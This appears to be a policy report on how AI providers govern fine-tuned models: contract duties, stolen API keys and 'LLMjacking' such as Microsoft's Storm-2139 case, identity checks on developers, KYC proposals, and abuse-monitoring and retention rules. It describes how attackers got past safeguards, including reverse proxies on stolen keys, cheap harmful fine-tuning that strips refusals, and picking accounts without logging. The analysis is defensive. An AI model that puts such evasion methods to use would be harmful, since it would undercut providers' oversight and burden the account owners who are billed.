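A firm may keep using a tuned model after an analyst notices that it has stopped refusing harmful requests. OpenAI's 2025 agreement does not require the firm to report this, although it does require customers to report unauthorised access to an account. Thinking Machines' July policy requires a firm that builds one of the company's models into a product to tell the product's users about any serious risk it knows of, but does not require the firm to tell Thinking Machines.

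If a client hires the firm to test the client's own defences, and the firm has the model write malware for the test, the firm breaches Thinking Machines' July policy. The policy bans creating malicious code, even for authorised tests, unless Thinking Machines has agreed to an exception in writing. Google bans content that facilitates malware, so the firm would need one of Google's exceptions. OpenAI's wording is less clear. The client's consent makes the activity hard to call malicious, but OpenAI does not define "malicious" in its usage policies.

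If an employee used the model to attack a stranger instead, the employee would clearly have broken all three companies' rules. OpenAI and Thinking Machines hold customers responsible for what happens under their accounts, so the firm would be responsible for the attack. It would also have to cover the provider's costs if the victim sued.

The provider doesn't have to wait for any of this. OpenAI could treat the firm's use of the weakened model as a security emergency, and Thinking Machines could suspend access because of the security risk. Under the 2024 wording for Bedrock, AWS might first ask the firm to explain itself. Even if the firm explained its motives well, it could still lose access, because AWS may suspend customers that are unable to comply as well as those that are unwilling. A firm that can't get its model to refuse again may well count as unable.

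The firm's most sensible response would be to test how much the model now refuses, but this carries some risk on OpenAI's service. OpenAI makes customers responsible for judging whether a model's output is appropriate for their use, yet it also bans "unsolicited safety testing" and does not say whether the ban covers a customer's own tuned model. A cautious firm would ask for written permission before sending a few hundred requests for malware. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, but only for the partner, use and conditions it has approved.

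## Stolen keys and hijacked accounts, from 2024

Someone who steals a customer's API key gets past every check that customer has already passed. A thief with Fernside's key doesn't need an ID, a business address or a payment history, because Fernside has supplied all three. The provider's system accepts the key, runs the request and charges Fernside. Fernside may get the blame too, since its contract makes it responsible for what happens under its account.

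Vetting can make a key more valuable. An established OpenAI customer can have a monthly limit of $200,000, far more than a newcomer gets. Microsoft runs its own version of the service, Azure OpenAI. Trusted customers there can apply for full control of the content filters, as the company explained in a court filing, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). Others can apply to switch off abuse monitoring, and Microsoft then stores none of their prompts. A thief with one of these customers' keys would probably get the same freedom.

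### Storm-2139

That filing is part of the best-documented case of stolen model access, Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. Nearly all public information about the group comes from Microsoft, so this description relies on one side's allegations.

In July 2024, Phillip Misner, the head of Microsoft's AI incident team, learned that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. His team revoked the key. More customers' keys then appeared on an anonymous message board, and Microsoft began a company-wide security response.

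The keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Masada wrote in Microsoft's *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the group had used credentials scraped from public websites. Microsoft was more cautious in court, alleging systematic theft but saying it did not know exactly how the group had obtained every key.

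Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the software. One program let people who couldn't code request images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Another ran a reverse proxy, a server that forwarded those requests to Microsoft using stolen keys. Providers adapted the tools and sold access at various prices, with instructions for making forbidden images. Users made thousands of harmful images, and the keys' owners paid for the computing.

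Microsoft noticed the theft because of the content the thieves generated. Its amended complaint added three users who had used stolen access but, as far as Microsoft could tell, had not produced anything its rules forbid. Abuse monitoring checks mainly for harmful content and suspicious patterns of use, so it could easily miss such users, whose requests might look much like the account owner's.

The group used stolen keys from 26 July until at least 17 September 2024, more than seven weeks after Microsoft first noticed. Microsoft told the court that the abuse would have continued if the company had not cancelled the affected customers' credentials and issued new ones.

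Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. It brought claims under computer fraud, copyright, trademark and racketeering laws, plus two under Virginia law. The court let the company seize a website the group relied on, which also gave investigators a source of evidence.

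When the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the group speculated about who the unnamed defendants were. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another. On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. By May it was referring people in the US and elsewhere to law enforcement.

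Microsoft presented the infighting as evidence that legal action deters abusers. The legal action may have deterred some of them, and it did produce names. But Microsoft also told the court that the defendants would probably start again if they got more stolen keys. Replacing the keys stopped the abuse of these customers' accounts, and Microsoft could do that without identifying the abusers.

### The bills

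Security researchers had described this kind of theft before Microsoft noticed Storm-2139. In May 2024, *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) reported an attack that Brucato's team at the security firm Sysdig had observed. "LLMjacking" is Sysdig's name for the theft of access to large language models. The attackers broke into a system running outdated software, stole its cloud credentials and tried to use them to access Anthropic's Claude. They had a script that checked whether stolen credentials worked on any of ten AI services.

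Brucato calculated a worst-case cost to the victim of just over $46,000 a day, assuming that a thief used Claude 2 around the clock at the maximum rate, 500,000 tokens a minute, in four of Amazon's regions. This would also use up the owner's quota and could lock the owner out of its own service.

At the time, cloud customers had to request access to a model before using it, sometimes by filling in a short form. Brucato called this a "speed bump" for attackers and warned against treating it as security. Sysdig's later findings supported him. CyberInsider reports that thieves had begun using stolen credentials to switch on models the account owner had never enabled, and that some attacks cost more than $100,000 a day.

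By 2026 actual losses had reached that scale. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) drew on investigations by Google's security staff at several cloud and AI providers. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that some victims incurred over $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day, and some lost $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves. Google also believes that a service selling unlimited AI use for about $60 a month runs on stolen keys. The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*).

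Small companies can suffer more from much smaller thefts. KPMG describes a team of three developers in Mexico whose Google bill was usually $180 a month. Thieves charged over $82,000 to its account in 48 hours, and the team faced possible bankruptcy.

Organisations that specialise in AI can also be slow to notice a stolen key. In March 2026, thieves stole an API key from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They used $600,000 of credits, and Woollacott (2026) reported in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that nobody noticed for weeks. METR was not paying for the usage, which may help explain the delay, since many owners would find out from an unexpectedly large bill.

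### What a thief could do with fine-tuning

A customer with a tuned model can lose data as well as money. Fernside trained its model on real emails to veterinary clinics, so a thief could prompt it for details about the clinics or their clients. Losing the training file would be worse, because it contains the emails themselves and OpenAI keeps it until Fernside deletes it. Whether a thief can read the file with a stolen key depends on the provider and the key's permissions.

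A thief might also start a fine-tuning job in the owner's name. Microsoft's complaint describes three interfaces to its OpenAI service. One manages resources and deploys models, another handles fine-tuning and file uploads, and the third runs models. API keys work for the second and third. By that description, a thief with the kind of key Storm-2139 stole could upload a harmful dataset and start a job. The thief apparently could not use the key to deploy the finished model, which would limit the key's value. The broader cloud credentials in Sysdig's reports might not have that limit.

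Such a job would be hard to spot from the bill, since harmful fine-tuning can cost less than twenty cents. The job's record would list Fernside as the owner of both the harmful dataset and the resulting model.

OpenAI's decision to close fine-tuning to new users probably made established accounts more attractive to attackers, because someone with Fernside's key might still be able to start a job.

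No public case appears to show a thief stealing a tuned model or ordering tuning jobs on a hijacked account, though both remain possible. Microsoft alleges only image generation, the attackers Sysdig watched wanted ready-made models, and METR's key was for running public models. Brucato mentions extracting training data as a possible motive but gives no example. The lack of cases is only weakly reassuring, because investigators mostly find thefts through huge bills or shocking content, and a cheap tuning job may not produce either.

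### Protecting the key

The simplest precaution is to keep keys out of places where strangers can find them. Developers often paste a key into code that they later publish. GitGuardian, a company that searches for such leaks, found 1.27 million exposed secrets linked to AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before, according to Security Ledger (2026). Scanning helps if the owner cancels the key before a thief copies it, but thieves run scanners too. Scanning also can't find a key that someone stole from a private computer and never posted.

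An ordinary key works until somebody cancels it. Microsoft advises customers to replace their keys regularly and to use its Entra login service for serious applications. Software that logs in through Entra uses a temporary token instead of a key, and the customer can give each person or program its own permissions. If METR's key had expired after a day, the thieves would have needed to steal access again each day.

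Tokens help only if they expire soon enough. Okta, which sells login software, counted stolen tokens that let the holder into an account without signing in. Of 561 tokens for Anthropic accounts, 164 had not expired by 2 August 2026. Of 9,829 tokens for Google accounts, 9,213 had not expired, though those tokens covered all of Google's services, not just AI.

Narrow permissions limit the damage a stolen key can do. Fernside's email software needs to run only one model, so its key shouldn't be able to upload files or start fine-tuning jobs. A thief then couldn't use the key for harmful fine-tuning, but could still use Fernside's tuned model. Permissions can also grow without the owner noticing. KPMG reports that a default setting on Google's cloud could give old keys for services such as Maps access to Google's Gemini models. Developers had sometimes published those keys years earlier, when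 exposing them was much less dangerous.

Spending alerts are useful against resellers, who consume as much as they can. But an alert only notifies the owner, and a thief can spend $82,000 over a weekend. A hard cap should work better, although IBM's *LLMjacking* reports that thieves have got past usage caps in some cases. Neither measure would catch a twenty-cent tuning job. To catch one, Fernside would need an alert for every new job.

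Logging may deter some thieves. Sysdig saw the attackers check whether the account owner was recording prompts and answers, and the developers of a proxy program linked to the attack said the program would not use Amazon keys with logging switched on. Amazon left prompt logging off by default, so customers who had not turned it on were better targets.

### Locking a tuned model to its owner

In *Identity Lock*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to make a tuned model useless to someone who has only the key. The owner chooses a wake phrase, such as "Hey! SylphicMind!", and adds it to the start of 90% of the prompts in the training data, keeping their correct answers. The other 10% don't get the phrase, and the owner replaces their answers with "Sorry, I don't know." In one tuning job, the model learns to answer when it sees the phrase and refuse when it doesn't. The owner doesn't need the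 provider's help, because the method only involves editing the dataset.

The researchers tested the method on six open models and on GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's own tuning service. On multiple-choice questions, the locked GPT-4o mini let through 1% of queries without the phrase and 98% with it. Once unlocked, it was 77% accurate, compared with 70% for an ordinary tuned version, so the lock did not reduce its accuracy. It leaked more in medical conversations, where it let through 19.45% of queries without the phrase. At that rate, a thief who can ask thousands of questions could learn a lot.

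Models locked with everyday words were easy to unlock with other words. When Su and colleagues locked one of the open models with "Vivid", synonyms such as "Lively" unlocked it almost every time, and the random word "Spark" unlocked it for a third of queries. They recommend invented words because the invented name "SylphicMind" resisted most guesses, though the guess "EtherealMind" still unlocked the model for 99.81% of queries. They point out that a provider or owner could notice someone guessing, because wrong guesses would produce a long run of refusals.

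A more practical weakness is that Fernside's software would have to send the phrase with every request, so the phrase would probably be stored in the same code as the key, and a leak of one would often expose both. The lock also doesn't protect the rest of the account. A thief could still run OpenAI's standard models at Fernside's expense or, if the key allowed it, start new jobs.

Locking a model with a phrase could also interfere with the provider's safety checks, because a test without the phrase would mostly get refusals and show little about the model's normal behaviour. Providers could reasonably ask customers for the phrase before testing.

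### When the victim loses access

Stopping a hijacking can also cut off the account's owner. If the thief has only a key, the provider can cancel it and leave the account open. If the thief can log in to the account, cancelling one key may achieve little because the thief can create another. In that case, it makes sense that OpenAI can suspend accounts that seem hijacked.

Suspension is disruptive for a customer with a tuned model. Fernside could move to another company's standard model the same day, but its tuned model exists only on OpenAI's machines, so the clinics would have to do without it until OpenAI restored the account.

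The provider may also mistake the victim for the abuser. Microsoft normally emails a customer after confirming abuse and gives the customer a chance to explain or fix the problem. It makes exceptions for severe or recurring abuse, and people who buy access to a stolen key from a reseller can easily commit both. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft found that the keys were stolen, replaced them and helped the owners improve their security. Microsoft does not mention suspending any of the victims in what it has published about the case.

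A wrongly suspended owner would have to appeal, ideally with records showing requests from unfamiliar places or at unusual hours. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for 30 days by default, so if an owner takes weeks to notice a theft, as METR did, the earliest evidence may already be gone. A customer with zero data retention has even less evidence. Fernside should therefore keep its own record of the requests its software sends. It could then compare that record with the provider's bill to show which requests came from someone else.

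## Identity checks on developers, from April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking customers to prove who they were before they could use some of its newest models. Until then, a new customer could usually start with an email address and a payment card. OpenAI called the new status Verified Organisation.

Customers needed a government-issued ID to verify an organisation, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025). OpenAI accepted IDs from more than 200 countries but warned that some organisations would not qualify. It explained that a small minority of developers were breaking its usage policies, and it wanted to reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models available to everyone else.

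Singh suggested that OpenAI might also want to stop people copying its models. Earlier that year, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI was investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had taken large amounts of data through the API to train its own models.

*OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a customer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes the process. OpenAI first required a payment method, even from a customer who still had credit, and then sent the customer to Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Persona typically asks for a photo of an ID and a selfie. It compares the details on the ID with official databases, checks that the selfie shows a live person, and matches the face to the photo on the ID.

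By June 2026 OpenAI had added checks on businesses.

| | April 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Government ID and a selfie | Business records, a personal ID or both, depending on the product |
| Limit on reuse | One organisation per ID every 90 days | One account or organisation per person |
| If the check fails | Customer keeps the models it already has | The same, with a retry or appeal only where OpenAI offers one |

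For a business, OpenAI may now compare the application with company or tax records and screen it for compliance and other risks. It may also ask the applicant to show that they are authorised to act for the company. For a personal check, it accepts only an original, physical ID, not a scan or a driving licence stored on a phone. OpenAI may block anyone who tries to verify several accounts.

### Which tuning jobs needed an ID

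OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning to the public in May 2025, but only to verified organisations. On the same day, it let customers on every paid tier use ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, according to Chris McKay of the news site Maginative. Fernside could therefore have tuned that model on its veterinary emails without an identity check.

OpenAI left ordinary fine-tuning open to unverified customers, so someone with a harmful dataset could still use it without an ID check. Researchers had used this method to remove the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo and later GPT-4o. The ID requirement covered a newer method whose potential for abuse was less well documented.

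OpenAI may have had good reasons to be careful with reinforcement fine-tuning, the newer method. The customer supplies the grader that decides which answers earn a reward. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the grader can measure anything the customer cares about, including accuracy, style and safety, so a malicious customer could try to reward harmful answers. The method also works only on o4-mini, a reasoning model much more capable than GPT-4.1 nano.

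Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried the service about a month after it opened. In *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, he reported that OpenAI accepted his photos of an ID and a face immediately. Abusers faced other obstacles besides the ID check. OpenAI moderated the jobs by default and tested finished models against its usage policies. Training cost $100 an hour, and even customers on the highest spending tier could run only four jobs a day.

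OpenAI's current verification page does not mention fine-tuning. The requirement matters less now in any case, because OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new customers.

OpenAI also used the check to restrict models that customers couldn't fine-tune. When it released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, customers on its three lowest paid tiers needed verification to use them, according to the same forum thread. Customers on the top two tiers could use the models without verification, but could not receive summaries of the models' reasoning.

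These rules seem better suited to preventing distillation than dangerous use. Anyone who wanted the reasoning summaries to train a rival model had to verify their identity regardless of how much they spent, but someone who wanted harmful answers could avoid the ID check by spending more. Greenblatt put the cost of reaching the top tier at $1,000. OpenAI might reply that high-spending customers have longer records and more to lose, so a second check on them adds less.

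### What a successful check proves

Persona also asks for a selfie, because a genuine ID doesn't show that the applicant is the person it was issued to. Matching a live face to the photo makes it much harder to use an ID from a stolen wallet or a leaked database, but it doesn't stop the ID's real owner from verifying an account for somebody else.

A company registration shows that a business legally exists. Anyone can look up a real company's name and number, so OpenAI also needs evidence that the applicant is authorized to act for the company. A shell company, which exists legally but does little or no business, can also have genuine papers.

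A payment method is the weakest evidence of identity. It shows only that a bank or card company accepted the payment, and the card may be stolen. It still gives the provider somebody to bill and a financial record to start from if the police become involved.

None of these checks establishes an applicant's intent. OpenAI asks businesses about their activities or intended use, but a dishonest applicant can give a harmless answer. The checks also cannot show who is using the account later, for instance after an employee has left.

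Identity checks are most useful after something has gone wrong. A developer banned for abuse can open another account with a new email address in minutes, but can't so easily pass an identity check as someone else. Limiting each person to one account therefore helps OpenAI recognise someone it has already banned. The checks also make an honest but careless developer easier to contact.

### Checks at Anthropic, Google and Amazon

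The four big providers differ in what they can establish about a customer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared their documentation as of 22 May 2026. All four could tie a request to an account, which Ansari distinguished from full know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

Anthropic's privacy policy comes closest to OpenAI's scheme. It allows the company to collect ID documents, biometric data such as face scans, and proof of age in defined circumstances. Ansari also cites Anthropic's security certificates as evidence for this kind of control, but these cover how well Anthropic runs its own systems, not who its customers are.

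Ansari describes Amazon's login system, which identifies each user or program within a customer's account, and a log of what they did. Google keeps similar records. It always logs administrative changes, but customers have to switch on the logs that show who accessed data. Fernside's owner could use these tools to work out which employee's login started a tuning job. Google or Amazon would still need other evidence that Fernside is a real veterinary email company.

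Both companies may check customers in ways Ansari doesn't cover, for instance when a customer sets up billing or signs a large contract. His entry on account identity also leaves out OpenAI's verification scheme, so it can't show which provider checks developers most strictly.

### The case for KYC

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require American banks to find out who really owns a business customer, watch its later transactions and report suspicious ones to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out the computing power used to train AI.

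Under the scheme, a provider would identify the customer's directors and beneficial owners (anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it). It would check these details against government registers and ask in general terms what the customer wanted the computing for. Afterwards, it would look for signs that the customer was doing something else, such as training a model after saying it would only run one. It would report high-risk customers to the government and share information with other providers, so that a customer couldn't hide a large project by splitting it among several providers.

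Egan and Heim's best argument for the scheme is that a provider can cut off rented computing at any time, while a government can't easily recall a chip after a buyer has shipped it abroad. The same argument applies to hosted fine-tuning.

Egan and Heim's scheme would not have caught harmful fine-tuning, however. They suggested applying it to customers who used about as much computing as it took to train GPT-4, an amount estimated to cost $50 million. The experiment with ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. They deliberately set the threshold high to find the few organisations building the most powerful models, and acknowledged that smaller models could also be dangerous and would need other safeguards.

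They also suggested a lighter check for all cloud customers, with full investigations only above the threshold. OpenAI's verification resembles that lighter check. It establishes a name and sometimes a registered business, but the published requirements don't include a list of the company's owners.

Egan and Heim worried that a cloud company could ask about a customer's purpose but would struggle to check the answer, because customers expect it not to look at their data. A tuning provider such as OpenAI can check more easily because it already holds the training file. If Fernside claims to sort veterinary emails, OpenAI can see whether the file contains them.

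*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind's safety researchers, recommends that AI developers vet users and limit access to fine-tuning. Ansari's analysis supports combining the two. He found that fine-tuning can remove controls inside a model, such as learned refusals, while controls on the platform around it can survive. For example, a customer can't use fine-tuning to erase the provider's record of who ordered the job.

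### The US proposal that stalled

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making some of these checks compulsory. Its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify their foreign customers' identities. The proposal also included monitoring and reporting duties, and it covered foreign resellers of American computing, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

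The proposal might not have applied to a service like OpenAI's. It mainly targeted companies that rent out computers on which customers run their own software. A fine-tuning customer uploads a file and chooses some settings, while the provider runs the software. Even if the rule had covered fine-tuning, its identity checks were aimed at foreign customers, so they might have done little to deter an American abuser.

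The government took comments until 29 April 2024, but no final rule appears to have followed. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still described the rule as unfinished, based on a copy collected in March 2025.

By then the proposal had lost part of its legal basis. It relied on an executive order Donald Trump signed in January 2021 and on Joe Biden's later order on AI, which Trump revoked on the day he returned to office in January 2025. The national emergency behind the 2021 order continues, because Trump extended it for another year in a March 2026 Federal Register notice. The government may therefore still have the authority to require identity checks, but the rule is only a proposal, so it doesn't bind providers.

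More recent American measures have focused on China's access to advanced chips. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a bill that two members of Congress introduced in June. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department.

On 15 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule meant to stop companies getting around chip export controls by using data centres in other countries. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the Trump administration's term for AI and does not mention identity checks. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule restricts chip sales to outside data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences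 for five more countries. The rule probably makes little difference to a small company fine-tuning a model on OpenAI's machines.

### The cost to honest developers

Many developers objected to giving a copy of their ID and a face scan to a company they had never chosen to deal with. One forum user read Persona's privacy policy as allowing the company to pass personal data to its own suppliers. The customer who described the verification process argued that it broke an Oregon law on driving licences. The law, as quoted in the thread, lets a business scan a licence to check the identity of someone who isn't paying cash, but not store what it reads. It is unclear whether the law treats a photo as a scan.

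KYC's supporters can answer part of the privacy objection. Egan and Heim's scheme would mostly use information that a company has already given its bank, and the provider would not have to read the customer's code or data. OpenAI can also check a business without scanning anyone's face, as it does for advertisers. But a developer working alone without a registered company may have no alternative to a personal ID.

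Developers may also fail the check because of their nationality or documents. OpenAI excludes people whose countries it doesn't support, and some people in supported countries have only a digital ID. Excluding some developers may be partly the purpose of the check. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* gave blocking malicious developers and those from what it called rogue countries as one likely reason for it. OpenAI has a reasonable case for requiring physical documents, because a copied image is easier to alter. Rejected customers keep the models they already have, but this helps them less when OpenAI puts more of its new models behind the check.

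The forum thread *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible* contains an innocent example of a borrowed identity. A customer who had failed the check made his wife an administrator of the account, and she passed with her own ID. OpenAI then had the name and face of someone who may never have used the service. Another participant argued that abusers would get around the check while honest developers were inconvenienced, and wanted OpenAI to judge customers by their behaviour instead.

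If OpenAI bans an account verified with a borrowed ID, the person who lent the ID may be unable to verify another, and a group that wants twenty accounts needs twenty willing people or twenty good forgeries. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to split up their computing in the same way, and recommended that providers look for multiple accounts that belong to one customer.

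OpenAI has responded least well to the complaint that the check rejects legitimate customers. In the same thread, one developer described uploading a passport seven times before the system recognised it, then failing the face check. Another said their phone camera went out of focus whenever the face check began. Several received an expired link and could not get a new one. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a long-standing customer complained that the check had confirmed an ID as genuine but OpenAI had refused access without giving a reason or allowing another attempt.

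In a forum reply, someone who appears to work for OpenAI attributed some refusals to "internal trust criteria" and offered to pass mistakes on for manual review. OpenAI now says that staff cannot override a result and that it will not give further details about a decision. Keeping the criteria secret makes it harder for abusers to tailor applications to them. But OpenAI could tell an applicant that a photo was blurred without revealing anything useful to abusers, and it could let staff correct obvious mistakes.

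Cost may explain why it doesn't. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies spent $40.7 billion preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022. They expected their own scheme to be affordable because it covered only a few very large customers. OpenAI has to check customers who may have spent only $5, and a few minutes of a reviewer's time could cost more than that. Automation makes checks on such small customers affordable, but it leaves rejected applicants with no one to ask.

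### Have the checks reduced abuse?

OpenAI's verification page gives no figures on abuse before and after April 2025, on how many banned customers the check has kept out, or on how often legitimate applicants fail. The complaints on the forum show that some do fail, but people who pass on the first attempt, as Greenblatt did, have less reason to post.

Ansari assessed account identity and request tracing against twelve types of adversary, from a weak end user to a government-backed company running a model. His ratings rest on his judgement rather than on measured abuse. He rated these controls adequate against two types, partly adequate against two, inadequate against two and irrelevant to the other six. He found none of the controls he studied adequate against a highly capable, state-level company running the model.

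Banking has a longer record, but it mostly covers whether companies follow the rules. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied, according to Egan and Heim. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, but customers also tried harder to avoid being reported. Neither change shows whether money laundering fell.

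OpenAI could measure the check's effect on fine-tuning by counting how often people it has banned try to verify again and how often they succeed. Comparing verified customers with unverified ones would be misleading, because people who expect to break the rules are less likely to volunteer an ID. A low rate of abuse among verified customers could mean that the check deters abusers, or only that abusers stayed with the kinds of fine-tuning that didn't require it.

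## How providers monitor tuning jobs and tuned models

Abuse monitoring continues after the one-time identity check for as long as a customer uses a tuned model, which may be years. In serious cases, an automatic flag can lead to a suspension. Providers differ most in how much text they store and whether their staff may read it.

### From a flagged request to a suspension

Microsoft describes the early steps in the most detail. If Fernside had built its model there instead of at OpenAI, a classifier would check each clinic's email and the draft reply for harmful content. A filter can stop a reply that exceeds a set threshold. These checks catch blatant requests but can miss abuse that shows only over time.

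Microsoft therefore also looks for content or behaviour that recurs within an account. When its algorithms find signs of abuse, they may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. By default, AI models review the sample without storing the text, and employees join in when necessary. Employees can open only text that the system has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern. They look up individual requests by number, on secured computers, with a team manager's approval.

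Microsoft may continue automated review even for customers it allows to opt out of storage and human review. If the automated review finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit their access or ask them to accept human review.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes what happens next more precisely, at least for GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If these requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

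OpenAI can also act against one of a customer's users if the customer attaches a scrambled ID for each user to its requests. It can delay that user's answers while it runs extra checks, or block the user completely. If Fernside attached a separate ID for each clinic, one clinic's abuse might not cut off the others. But a mistaken block would be serious, because OpenAI currently can't undo one.

Google lists four responses to violations on the Gemini API, its service for developers: an email, temporary limits, temporary suspension and, for serious violations, permanent account closure. AWS emails its questions to the address on the account and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply, according to the European edition of its Bedrock guide. A small company could therefore lose access if nobody reads that inbox.

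### What each provider keeps

Nova Forge lets Amazon's customers build their own versions of its Nova models and run them on SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes fully automated monitoring. No employee reviews customers' inputs or their models' outputs, and SageMaker stores neither. Classifiers record the type of harm they detect and a confidence level, and AWS uses these results to find recurring behaviour.

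This protects customers' privacy but makes mistakes harder to correct. If a customer disputes a flag, AWS has no original text to check, and the customer's own logs may be the only record. AWS also can't run an improved classifier over past traffic.

| Service or models | What the provider may keep | Whether its staff may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Forge on SageMaker | No prompts or answers | No |
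| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS describes only automated review |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | Flagged traffic |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Yes, except for customers with a master agreement |
| "Google Frontier Models" | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Flagged prompts, with the same exception |
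| "Advanced AI" on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Flagged prompts |
| Gemini API | Prompts, context and answers, 55 days | Flagged content |
| Anthropic's "Covered Models" | Prompts and answers, at least 30 days | Automated review by default |

Google has three sets of monitoring rules on its cloud. For most of its own models, it may log prompts only after a classifier finds something suspicious. The rule does not mention logging answers, so it is a poor fit for tuned models, because tuning that weakens a model's refusals shows up in its answers. Customers who have a Google Cloud Master Agreement instead of the standard online terms are exempt by default.

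The "Google Frontier Models" rules currently cover one model, a version of Gemini 4 Argon labelled "Cyber Permissive". Google may log prompts and responses, but it stores the logs inside the customer's own cloud environment. It may also turn the logs into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments that software can compare to find repeated patterns.

"Advanced AI" covers some of the strongest models from other companies, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Customers must accept Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* to use them. The addendum allows Google to keep data for up to 60 days. Google's technical documentation gives a period of 30 days, so Google could double its current retention without asking customers to sign anything new.

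Anthropic has gone furthest in overriding earlier privacy promises. Under the Covered Models clause in its service terms, it may keep and review data about the use of these models even if it has promised the customer zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Mythos and Fable. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after the retention period, unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep the data.

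AWS stores Fable traffic itself and does not share it with Anthropic, but Google requires customers to let it share data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with Anthropic.

### Finding patterns without reading the text

Anthropic defends its 30-day rule by arguing that serious misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. A system that checks each exchange and immediately discards it would miss the connection between those tasks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen credentials are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour.

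In August 2026, OpenAI agreed about the problem but proposed a different remedy. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in a version still in development, on OpenAI's machines under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI staff learn the category and severity of an alert but cannot read the conversation. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's retention rule.

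In September, Anthropic announced its own answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software analyses it. Flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention, though on Bedrock that exception ends on 31 December 2026.

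Sending flags to the customer works well when a bank wants to catch a rogue employee or a thief using its key, but not when the people who receive the flags are the abusers. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI also gets a signal it can use for enforcement. But a category and severity alone may not be enough to tell a malware gang from a security firm, and OpenAI would depend on the customer to share the evidence.

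### Which rules expressly cover tuned models

Microsoft and Amazon are the clearest that their safeguards cover tuned models. Microsoft applies its real-time checks to models "base or fine-tuned", and Amazon wrote its Nova Forge rules specifically for customised models. OpenAI's safety test covers every tuned model, and its default abuse monitoring logs cover all API use, which would include requests to a tuned model.

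OpenAI's seven-day warning process covers GPT-5 and later, while OpenAI offers ordinary fine-tuning only on the older GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI could still suspend a customer with a tuned GPT-4.1 model under its contract, but it might not give a week's warning.

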